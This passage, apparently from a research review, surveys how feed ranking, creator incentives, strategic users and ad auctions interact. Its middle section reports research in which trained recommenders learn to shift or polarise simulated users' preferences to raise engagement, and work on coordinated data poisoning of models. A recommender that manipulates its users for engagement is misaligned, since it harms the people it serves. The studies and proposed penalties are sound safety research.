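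Those two experiments contrast with the ones that demoted hostile posts. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing a feed's political slant does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The size of the change probably matters too. On X, activists' posts made up about 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one, so people who switched still saw many of them. Piccardi and colleagues removed 90% of the flagged posts, and only from feeds that were at least 5% political to begin with.

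All of these effects are small, a couple of degrees out of 100 or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Opinion shifts of this size can matter across many millions of people, but they don't support the claim that a ranked feed routinely transforms a person's political views within a few weeks.

### What experiments on individuals miss

A bigger gap is common to every experiment described so far. Each one changed the feeds of a few thousand people on a platform that otherwise stayed the same. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ has the new ranking and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the share of all users who have it. Suppose person $i$'s hostility to the other party is

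$$Y_i = c + a z_i + b s,$$

where $a$ is the effect of one's own feed and $b$ the effect of living on a platform where others have the new ranking too. Everyone shares the same $s$, so when researchers subtract the control group's average from the treated group's, the last term cancels and they are left with $a$. If the platform gave everybody the new ranking, hostility would change by $a + b$. The experiment contains no information about $b$, however many people take part, unless they are a large share of the platform.

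Creators are one reason to expect that $b$ isn't zero. Suppose 2,500 people on a platform with 50 million users get a ranking that cuts their views of angry posts by 80%. A commentator who posts angrily for a general audience loses about 0.004% of those views and has no reason to notice. If everyone got the new ranking, the commentator would lose 80% and probably try posting differently. Any change in what commentators post would reach all users, including those in a control group.

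Milli and colleagues raise this limitation of the Facebook and Instagram results in their audit of Twitter. Stray and colleagues acknowledge it in their own work and expect the missing effect to be helpful, because less polarized people share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians might change their tone to suit the new ranking. That is plausible, but journalists and politicians could also learn to imitate the markers of compassion that a classifier rewards, so even the sign of $b$ is uncertain.

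Earlier exposure causes a similar difficulty. Many participants in these studies had used ranked feeds for years before being assigned to a group. If a ranking changes what people consider a normal way to argue, it had already done so in both groups, and a few weeks or months with a different feed may not undo the change.

### How ranking teaches people what to post

In the November 2026 commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson argues that research has concentrated too much on whether a feed changes the person reading it. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience than others, and people who post can see which ones did well and make more like them. This gradually changes the stock of messages for everybody, including people whose opinions no single post would have moved. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment"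 and argues that this is why feeds can pose serious risks even when studies of short-term persuasion find weak effects.

The argument reconciles the evidence, but it needs separate support because a null result on persuasion is equally compatible with no harm at all. It depends first on people posting more of whatever gets rewarded. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* gives status as a motive, because people seek it and so repeat the behaviour that brings them attention.

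*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares encourage people to express outrage, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People whose expressions of outrage had received more likes and shares than usual were more likely to express outrage later. The tweets alone can't prove that the feedback was the cause, since a scandal could produce both outraged tweets and a receptive audience. The study therefore also included two experiments that controlled the feedback, with 240 people in total, and these supported the same conclusion.

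They also found that users learned from the people they followed, adjusting their tone to what was normal in that group. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes and shares made less difference to whether someone expressed it. A ranking could therefore encourage outrage both by rewarding the people who post it and by making it look normal to everyone else.

A more recent experiment found no sign of this in people's own behaviour. Brady and another team built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking, and assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one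 before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

The two results are compatible. The Bluesky experiment changed what participants saw, but most of the people reading their posts were presumably using other feeds, so an outraged post earned about as many likes as before. The eight-week experiment therefore tested learning by example but barely tested learning by reward. Still, it suggests that seeing more outrage isn't enough to make people quickly produce more of it.

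Direct evidence that a change in ranking altered what professionals post is scarcer. The Polish party that said it had become more negative after Facebook's 2018 change was relying on its own estimate. Posts could also become angrier without anyone learning to post differently, if calm commentators lost their audience and gave up while angry ones stayed. The remedy might then be different, because the platform would have to win back the people who had left.

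### A model of clickbait and quality

Rewarding engagement can encourage good content as well as bad. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can win attention either by making something better or by using tricks such as a misleading thumbnail.

A video has quality $q$ and trickery $g$. The site ranks videos by engagement, which is $q + g$. The viewer's benefit is $1 + q - g$, and a viewer who expects a negative benefit doesn't watch. Each unit of quality costs the creator 1, and each unit of trickery costs $\gamma$, which is less than 1. Two creators compete for one viewer, who is worth 1 to the creator the site recommends.

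Since tricks are cheaper, a creator who wants a little engagement uses only tricks. At $g = 1$ the viewer is about to leave, so from there on each extra unit of trickery needs a unit of quality to make up for it. The most manipulative videos are therefore also the best made. In equilibrium, each creator picks a total spend at random between 0 and 1, because every extra 0.1 spent then raises the chance of winning by exactly 0.1. The averages for the recommended video are:

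| Cost of tricks, $\gamma$ | Quality | Trickery | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

Quality falls when tricks require more resources. When tricks require none, both creators use them up to the limit and have to compete on quality. When tricks do require resources, creators spend part of their budget on them, and many use too few for the viewer to demand quality in return. The viewer is still slightly better off because there is less trickery to put up with. A platform that judged a crackdown on clickbait by production quality alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it had failed.

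If the site picked a video at random, neither creator would have a reason to spend anything, and the viewer would get a benefit of 1, far more than in any row of the table. The paper proves that, in its fuller model, engagement ranking can be worse for users than random recommendations, and the average quality people consume can fall as tricks become more costly. It also reports that quality and trickery are positively correlated in Twitter data, as predicted.

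The comparison with random choice depends heavily on the assumption that a video made with no effort is still worth 1 to the viewer. If it were worth 0, the viewer would get nothing under either system. The simplified version also relies on creators knowing exactly how much trickery a viewer will tolerate. Its more durable lesson is that a platform can't judge a ranking by applying it to the videos it already has, because creators would make different videos under a different ranking. Dean and colleagues note that most simulators of recommender systems wrongly treat the available content as fixed, and that researchers have mostly modelled viewers and creators separately.

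### Viewers who steer their own feeds

Viewers can be strategic too. Suppose someone enjoys celebrity gossip now and then, but has learned that one click fills the page with it for a week. To avoid that, they may skip a gossip video they would have liked, and the site will wrongly record a lack of interest.

Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model strategic user behaviour as a repeated game between a user and a platform. They find that this behaviour can help the platform at first, since users who exaggerate their tastes are easier to serve. In the longer run it corrupts the data, because the platform learns how people behave under its current system, which may be a poor guide to how they would behave under another. This is a problem for inverse propensity scoring, which assumes that a viewer would react to a given video in the same way whichever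 rule had picked it.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people using a music player they had built. They told some participants that the software mainly used their likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but their responses to different incentives suggest that this wasn't the main reason. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behave strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it.

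Lab participants who have just heard how a system works are more likely to think about it than people scrolling on a bus, so the 1.9 is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The survey answers are better evidence that the behaviour exists outside the lab, though they don't measure how often each person does it.

### Groups that coordinate their data

One viewer can steer only their own page, because one person's data hardly affects a model trained on millions of people, but a group can sometimes change the model for everyone. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large the group has to be.

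Suppose a freelancing site trains a model on a million CVs to predict who has a certain skill. A thousand freelancers agree to put an unusual symbol in their CVs and to list that skill. If the symbol appears in only 100 other CVs, then 1,000 of the 1,100 CVs that contain it also list the skill, and an accurate model will learn to associate the two. After that, a member can add the symbol to a new CV and the model will predict the skill. If $\alpha$ is the group's share of the data and $\xi$ is how often the signal occurs in everyone else's, the group is sure to outvote the others when

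$$\alpha > (1-\alpha)\xi.$$

With a rare signal, the group can therefore be very small (0.1% of the data in this case), but it would have to be far larger with a common one, such as the word "experienced". The model must also be flexible enough to pick up the pattern.

To test their theory, the researchers trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of CVs from a real freelancing platform, and confirmed that very small groups could control its predictions. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reports a similar result for music. By choosing carefully where to insert a song in their playlists, fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get it recommended up to 40 times as often as songs that appeared about equally often in the data.

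In both studies the researchers edited the records themselves, so they didn't test whether real people would cooperate or whether a company would notice and filter out the signal. The same technique would work for a group trying to spread a hoax.

Real campaigns are harder to evaluate. In #DeclineNow, couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash urged one another to refuse any order that paid less than $7, hoping the app would respond by offering more. There was no comparison group, so the campaign's effect on pay is difficult to separate from ordinary changes in demand. The campaign also had a free-rider problem, which the CV experiments avoided. A courier who refused an order lost that fare, while any increase in pay also went to the couriers who kept accepting everything.

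## Whether a learning system gains by changing its users

The freelancers and music fans in the last two experiments changed a model by changing its data. A model can also change its users, if training favours models that do so. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) gave an early general statement of this idea, in which software whose reward depends on what a user does gains by steering that user, whether or not the user benefits.

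### The argument in four premises

1. The objective counts what users do later, such as how much they watch next month.
2. What the site shows now affects that later behaviour.
3. Training credits today's choice of video with those later effects.
4. Some changes to users raise the score more than serving their present wishes does.

If all four conditions hold, training favours a system that changes its users. Suppose a viewer of the invented video site watches concert recordings for 10 minutes a visit. At first the viewer watches political arguments for only 4 minutes a visit, but after five visits the viewer comes to care about the disputes and watches for 15 minutes.

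| Visits counted | Minutes if the site shows concerts | Minutes if it shows political arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 |
| 11 | 110 | 110 |
| 30 | 300 | 395 |

A training method that counts one visit favours concerts, while one that counts 30 visits favours political arguments. Training can change the viewer even if nobody at the site intends it and the model has no concept of a preference, because training only selects the sequence of videos with the higher total over the visits counted.

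*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back after switching. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, changing the person becomes optimal once the horizon (the number of future steps that training counts) is long enough.

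Premise 1 holds wherever a company aims at retention. Premise 2 has some experimental support, since turning on X's ranking changed whom people followed and slightly changed what they thought. But a lasting change in someone's feed is weak evidence that the person has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a temporary campaign for one kind of content gives the recommender new data on people to whom it had rarely shown that content. If they keep seeing more of it after the campaign, the new data may have revealed a taste they already had.

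### Which training methods credit later behaviour

A model that predicts the next click doesn't satisfy premise 3. Its training examples record only whether a click followed a video, so training doesn't reward a video for what the viewer does next week. Such a model can still change people as a side effect, and its short horizon favours clickbait, which gets clicks today but erodes viewers' trust in the site. A longer horizon would reveal that damage, but it would also reward manipulation that takes time to work. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

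Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that increase the total reward over time, so it satisfies premise 3 by design. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning system, fully launched on the short-video app Kuaishou, that learns to shorten the time before users return. However, a method that can credit long-run effects may succeed for other reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines a deployed video recommender in which one correction to the training raised watch time by 0.85%. The evaluation did not test separately whether shaping users' later state contributed to the gain.

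Engineers can also take later behaviour into account themselves, by choosing between simple models according to their effect on retention. The image-sharing site Pinterest does something similar. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first studied what people who had been active on at most one day a week did just before becoming regular users. Saving images and following chains of related images were associated with becoming a regular user, while skimming many topics was associated with not becoming one, once the team allowed for how much each person had seen.

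The team then trained its ranking models to predict several such behaviours, and set the weights on these predictions outside the models. In tests on 1.5% of traffic over three to four weeks, one of the new rewards increased successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%. The training data link each image to what the same person did later that day, so the models learn only from effects that appear within hours. Effects over the following weeks influence the system through the engineers' choices. For example, the engineers tried penalising images that people opened for less than a second. Results on the home page improved, but retention among less active users worsened over a longer period, so the team changed the threshold for that group.

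That decision protected users, but the same procedure would also keep a version that brought people back by making them restless, because a retention test measures whether people return, not why. Choosing between a few versions could favour one that happened to have a broad influence on users, but it would be very unlikely to produce a plan with several steps for each viewer.

### Hidden incentives

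*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how selection can undo the protection that a short horizon gives. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own inputs. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't respond to it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the objective stays the same.

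In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant defection averages −0.5 points a round, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. The researchers trained the learner only on the current round's reward, so it was supposed to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

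They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to score higher, so their copies spread, and large populations often ended up cooperating. In a separate test without selection, a common reinforcement-learning method that was set to ignore the future still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Its successive moves tended to match, which made cooperation look more profitable than it was. Setting a learner to ignore the future therefore does not guarantee that it will behave short-sightedly.

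The researchers also built a toy news site where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Selecting recommenders for accurate click predictions made them accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At equal accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders responded to the incentive to change users.

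As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing an environment went to the next learner. This context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, but it didn't work well on the toy news site. A real site could try it by moving each candidate model to a different group of viewers every week. But that would also make it harder to trace slow damage, such as lost trust, to the model that caused it.

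Engineers who select models by user retention play a similar role to the selection step in these experiments, but with much less control. Population-based training repeatedly copies the winners' parameters within a single run, whereas a company may compare a few versions a month.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for whether a system exploits its influence on users. The test compares the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. If the two systems would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system exploits user tampering. Nobody can run this comparison on real people, but it is easy to run in a simulation.

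The simulation had five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session, a user received 30 recommendations, each for a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 75%.

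The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the other side, which few users clicked, and in the second half it showed posts from the user's own side. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because it had no way to polarise them. The strategy increases total clicks. For example, if eight right-wing posts were enough to bring the left-wing user to the limit, the last 23 recommendations would yield about 12 clicks (0.8 from the right-wing posts and 11.3 from 15 left-wing ones), compared with 9.2 from showing left-wing posts throughout.

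A much cruder rule, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the polarising strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also suggest that premise 4 held only narrowly, even in a simulation built to satisfy it. On a real service with noisy data, training might not find such a small advantage. Some of the cruder rule's random posts also polarised people by chance.

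### Penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking whether a recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it. They train a model on logs of what people saw and chose, then use it to estimate users' preferences and simulate how these would develop under the new recommender. They compare the simulated preferences with two "safe" references, the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would develop under random recommendations. A recommender can also be trained on the sum of its scores under all three sets of preferences, which penalises it for moving people far from either reference.

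The table shows how much simulated users would value the items they chose, judged by each set of preferences.

| Training | Current | Initial | Under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to serve. The short-horizon system moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift. The penalised system's high sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that sum. Its engagement was 30% lower, which is less than the short-horizon system achieved. Calling this loss slight, as the paper does, is generous, since few companies would accept it.

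In practice an operator would have to rely on estimated preferences. With estimates, the two reinforcement-learning systems stayed in the same order, but the unpenalised one looked safer than it was, with a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate users. Their simulated users behaved more predictably when they had certain preferences, so a system could gain by shifting users towards those preferences.

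Some recent work deliberately tries to shift users' preferences. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommender to lead a user, through a series of individually acceptable items, towards a target item that the platform has chosen. It measures success with a second recommender, trained on past behaviour, that simulates the user, so real people might respond quite differently. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) lists effective advertisement placement among the benefits of this approach, and notes that most earlier work doesn't clearly specify how to choose the targets.

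Pinterest's deployed system encourages new interests more gently. It doubles the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%, and time spent rose too. Some of these users may already have had those interests. But if any changed, the retention objective broadened their tastes, so an incentive to change users is not always an incentive to narrow their tastes.

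### Jazz and the narrow playlist

Suppose two music services each have a listener who enjoys varied pop and dislikes jazz. One service mixes in a little accessible jazz, then more demanding recordings, and after six months its listener loves jazz. The other plays songs more and more like the ones its model predicts best, until its listener is content with 50 similar tracks and skips everything else. Both listeners now play ten hours of music a week instead of five.

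The two changes look equally good in the listening figures, but most people would welcome the first and regret the second. Breadth explains only part of the difference. The jazz lover has gained a pleasure and the other listener has lost several, but someone who wants familiar background music for work might ask for the 50 tracks. The jazz would also seem more suspect if the service had promoted it only because jazz recordings were cheaper to license. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story can make the influence in their formal examples seem desirable without changing any of the numbers.

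The means of influence also matter. Burr and colleagues distinguish deception, coercion, trading and nudging. Clickbait is deception, and making someone watch an advertisement before a video is coercion, whereas offering a song the listener will enjoy is closer to a fair trade. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that deciding which changes of preference are legitimate requires understanding the mechanism behind them. A log of plays doesn't show why a listener's preferences changed.

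### Whose preferences should count

One could instead judge a service by the listener's own preferences, but these differ before and after the change. Let $r(a_t; u)$ be the value, under preferences $u$, of the music $a_t$ played in week $t$. The listener starts with preferences $u_0$ and ends with $u_T$, and $u^*$ is the set of preferences the listener would have after informed reflection.

| Standard | Quantity to maximise | Jazz | Narrow playlist |
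|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | $\sum_t r(a_t; u_0)$ | Bad | Bad |
| Later preferences | $\sum_t r(a_t; u_T)$ | Good | Good |
| Reflective preferences | $\sum_t r(a_t; u^*)$ | Probably good | Probably bad |

Neither the listeners' initial preferences nor their later ones distinguish the two cases. Reinforcement learning on engagement doesn't distinguish them either, because it scores each week by that week's preferences, $u_t$, and both listeners soon play more music.

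Using people's initial preferences as the standard protects them from unwanted change, but it also locks in whatever they wanted at the start. It can even push them into a life they hate, as in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. A better standard would count what people want to become, since a listener who dislikes jazz may hope to learn to like it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't express such wishes directly.

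Relying on later preferences has the opposite weakness, because any influence counts as acceptable if the person ends up approving of it. In another of their examples, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad to see conspiracy theories. People often judge better in hindsight, but hindsight is unreliable when the system can change how they judge.

Reflective preferences fit our intuitions about the music services best, but they are the hardest to measure. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence should leave people with values they endorse on reflection, and should stay within limits that guard against manipulation. They also review evidence that people form preferences partly while being asked about them, so the wording and order of questions affect the answers. An interview about the playlist might therefore help create the view it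 was meant to find. Someone also has to decide how much information and time are enough for reflection.

A more cautious rule, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, allows a system only if it would be better than no system under every set of preferences the person could reach. That rules out the narrow playlist, but it could also rule out the jazz, because the listener originally disliked it. In many of their examples, only a system that does nothing passes. They compared eight standards and found that each either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious to be useful.

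A music service could ask listeners in advance whether they want to explore, tell them when it is steering them, and let them go back. This would catch many of the cases where something is wrong by both their initial and their reflective preferences, though it wouldn't settle what $u^*$ is.

### How well the argument fits real services

The simulations of hidden incentives, tampering and preference shifts all rely on artificial users designed to be changeable. These simulations show that training can find a way to gain by changing users where one exists, which supports the argument's logic. They provide almost no evidence for premise 4, which concerns how real people respond. The field experiments found small changes in opinion but didn't test whether those changes made anyone more profitable to serve.

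Real users may also resist, and some already ignore content they like in order to steer their feeds. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person with an opinion of $x_0$ on a scale from −1 to 1, to whom a platform keeps recommending articles with position $u_0$. Someone who always clicks ends up at

$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the pull of the original opinion. With $x_0 = -1$, $u_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.6$, the opinion moves from −1 to −0.2. Someone who gradually clicks less drifts back to −1, but eventually stops using the platform altogether. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to social networks.

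Users who resist influence by cutting back or leaving weaken a system's incentive to change them, because a system trained on long-run use scores lower when people leave. But this resistance protects users only from influence they notice and dislike. A listener who is content with a narrow playlist, for example, has no reason to cut back.

Another objection is that deployed systems are optimised over too short a period to gain from changing their users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes most recommender systems as still "fundamentally myopic", and says that when companies do measure long-term value, they mostly measure retention. This is a good objection to claims that every feed is planning to reshape its users, but it has weakened as large services have adopted longer-term objectives. Kuaishou optimises its system directly to bring users back sooner, and Pinterest's engineers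 choose rewards that predict activity weeks later.

Long-run effects are nevertheless hard to learn from. Wang and colleagues note that data on whether people return are sparse, delayed and difficult to trace to any one recommendation. The easiest influences for training to find are therefore probably those rewarded within a session or a few days, such as getting someone to watch one more video. A way to change a person's tastes over six months would be much harder to discover by trial and error, unless the company set out to do so.

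## How an advertising auction learns from its own results

The invented video site also chooses which advertisement to run before each video, and again it sees reactions only to the ones it shows. But here the advertisers adjust their bids too, based on what their ads cost and what they brought in, so each auction depends partly on how the site ran the earlier ones.

### One auction, step by step

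Search engines and social networks typically hold an auction each time a page has room for an ad. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe how this worked at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. With a single position to fill, the steps are:

1. The software collects the ads whose advertisers want to reach this search. Each ad has a bid, $b$, which is the most its advertiser will pay for a click.
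2. A model trained on past clicks predicts the probability, $q$, that this user would click each ad.
3. The software multiplies the two. The score, $bq$, is what one showing would earn on average if the advertiser paid its full bid. The ad with the highest score wins.
4. If the user clicks, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score per 1,000 views |
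|---|---|---|---|
| X | $2 | 1% | $20 |
| Y | $1 | 3% | $30 |

Ad Y wins although its bid is half of X's. It could have matched X's score by bidding $20/30, or about $0.67, so it pays that amount per click. A thousand views then bring 30 clicks and $20 in revenue. Bing also set a reserve, which is a minimum score for each position. With a reserve of $25 per thousand views, Y would pay $0.83 per click.

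The predicted click rate affects what an advertiser pays as well as which ad wins. If Y's predicted rate rose to 4%, it could win with a bid of $0.50. An ad that attracts clicks therefore gets cheaper to run, so its advertiser can buy more showings with the same budget.

### When the prediction is wrong

Suppose X's true click rate is 2%. Its score should have been $40, and it should have won at $1.50 per click, earning the site $30 per thousand views instead of $20. But if the site never shows X, it collects no click data on X with which to correct the score.

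The opposite mistake is easier to fix. If Y's true rate is only 1.5%, the site shows Y, gets half the predicted clicks, and lowers the prediction at the next retraining. Y's score falls to $15, and the site shows X instead. An auction that retrains on its own results therefore tends to correct overestimates sooner than underestimates.

X isn't necessarily stuck, because the model may learn from similar ads or the site may do some exploration. X's advertiser can also solve the problem itself by bidding just over $3. It would pay $3 per click until the model learned the true rate, then could return to bidding $2 and paying $1.50. The advertiser would in effect be paying for the site's exploration, which a small business might not be able to afford. Bottou and colleagues point out that advertisers can use the same tactic to push irrelevant ads up the page.

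Another option is to rely less on the predictions. Bing's engineers tested a score of $bq^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1. If $\alpha = 0.5$, X scores $2 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.20$ and Y scores $1 \times \sqrt{0.03} = 0.17$, so X wins. If the original prediction for X was right, the site earns about $17 per thousand views instead of $20.

### Optimising for conversions

Many advertisers care more about sales than clicks. Ali, Korolova and colleagues explain in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that Facebook lets an advertiser bid for views, clicks or conversions (actions such as purchases). Facebook then shows the ad to the people in the chosen audience who seem most likely to produce that result.

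The purchase usually happens on the advertiser's own site, so the platform needs a report of it. A shop can add tracking code to its checkout page that notifies the platform of each sale. The platform matches the sale to a person who saw the ad, and the match becomes a training example. Suppose a running-shoe shop advertises to two kinds of people:

| Viewers | Clicks per 1,000 views | Clickers who buy | Sales per 1,000 views |
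|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain browsers | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Keen runners | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The ad goes mainly to the browsers if the shop optimises for clicks, and mainly to the runners if it optimises for conversions.

Conversions are closer than clicks to what the shop wants, but much rarer. It takes about 10,000 views to get 100 clicks from the runners, and about 100,000 to get 100 sales. Some sales also come days after the click, and until then the click looks like a failure.

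A conversion is still only a proxy for a sale that the ad caused. Someone who already has the shoes in their online basket may be very likely to buy with or without the ad. A model trained to predict conversions will rate this person highly, although the ad changes nothing. To find out which sales the ad caused, the shop would have to compare people who saw it with similar people to whom the platform deliberately didn't show it.

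### What click records missed at Bing

Even a very large log can be misleading about what makes people click. Bottou and colleagues used 4,000 Bing pages with at least two ads above the search results to examine whether a popular first ad makes users more or less likely to click the second. The table shows how often users clicked the second ad.

| Predicted click rate of first ad | All pages | Second ad predicted low | Second ad predicted high |
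|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

A popular first ad seems to raise the second ad's click rate over all pages but lower it within each of the right-hand columns. This is probably because people searching for something to buy click more on every ad, so the two ads' click rates rise together. The samples are small enough that all three differences could be due to chance, so the table illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about Bing.

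Bottou and colleagues add that fixing the model could lose money. A more accurate model would lower its predictions for second ads on commercial searches. Some of those ads would then fall below the reserve and move to the sidebar, where fewer people click.

### How advertisers react to a change

Testing a new auction rule on a small random sample of users can overstate the revenue gain, because advertisers don't react as they would to a full launch. Suppose the rule raises prices by 20% and the site tries it on 1% of users. An advertiser's average price rises by about 0.2%, which is too little to notice, so bids stay the same and the test shows a large gain in revenue from those users. After a full launch, advertisers face the whole 20% increase and many will bid less. Experiments on social feeds have the same problem, since creators have no reason to react when only a few thousand users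 see a different ranking.

Splitting the advertisers into groups as well doesn't easily solve this, because several of them compete in every auction. Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for both users and advertisers at once. Users' reactions, such as learning to ignore ads after seeing too many poor ones, can also take weeks to become measurable.

The first part of their solution measures a change's immediate effects by randomising the reserves for the prominent positions above the search results. On each page, Bing multiplied these reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and was usually between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks this produced data on 22 million pages. By reweighting the pages, much as in inverse propensity scoring, the researchers could estimate what would have happened at other reserve levels. The results of a separate test with reserves about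 18% lower closely matched their estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads, but clicks and revenue didn't change significantly.

These estimates deliberately leave out reactions. Bing randomised by page, so no user or advertiser experienced a consistently different system.

The second part estimates how advertisers would respond. Let $V$ be what a click is worth to an advertiser, and let $C(b)$ and $P(b)$ be the clicks it gets and the total it pays when it bids $b$. A rational advertiser maximises $V\,C(b) - P(b)$, which means choosing a bid where

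$$V = \frac{P'(b)}{C'(b)}.$$

For example, suppose that bidding ten cents more would bring an advertiser 50 more clicks a week and cost $100 more, or $2 for each extra click. If the advertiser is content with its current bid, a click must be worth about $2 to it. If a new auction rule then raised the cost of extra clicks to $2.40, the advertiser should lower its bid until they cost $2 again.

Solving these conditions for all active advertisers together predicts how each bid, $b_a$, would respond to a small change in some setting $\theta$. The full effect on revenue, $R$, is

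$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \sum_a \frac{\partial R}{\partial b_a}\frac{db_a}{d\theta}.$$

The user test measures only the first term. If a change directly brings in $10,000 a day but lower bids cost the site $6,000 a day, the net gain is $4,000 a day.

To estimate these quantities, Bing would have to see what happens at slightly different bids, but it can't raise an advertiser's bid at random and charge them for it. Bottou and colleagues change the predicted rate instead. Raising Y's predicted rate from 3% to 3.3% has the same effect on the ranking as raising its bid from $1 to $1.10. Bing can therefore charge Y the price for the higher prediction, about $0.61, while recording the price for the higher bid, $0.67.

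The method can't estimate what a click is worth to advertisers whose ads rarely appear, including many whom the model has underestimated. It also doesn't account for businesses that might start bidding after the change, and it assumes that advertisers have found their best bids and that the change is small. Bottou and colleagues wrote that they had not yet fully carried out the programme, so their evidence supports the randomised reserves much better than the predictions about bids.

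In the meantime, they suggested the simpler safeguard of tuning the auction to increase the total value of clicks to advertisers instead of Bing's revenue, while limiting the number of prominent ads. Raising prices alone improves this measure less than it improves revenue.

### Skewed delivery on Facebook

A platform that predicts who will respond to an ad can exclude people the advertiser wanted to reach. Ali and colleagues tested this by spending over $8,500 on their own Facebook ads. They ran the ads they were comparing at the same time, with the same budget and the same broad target audience, so that only the content differed.

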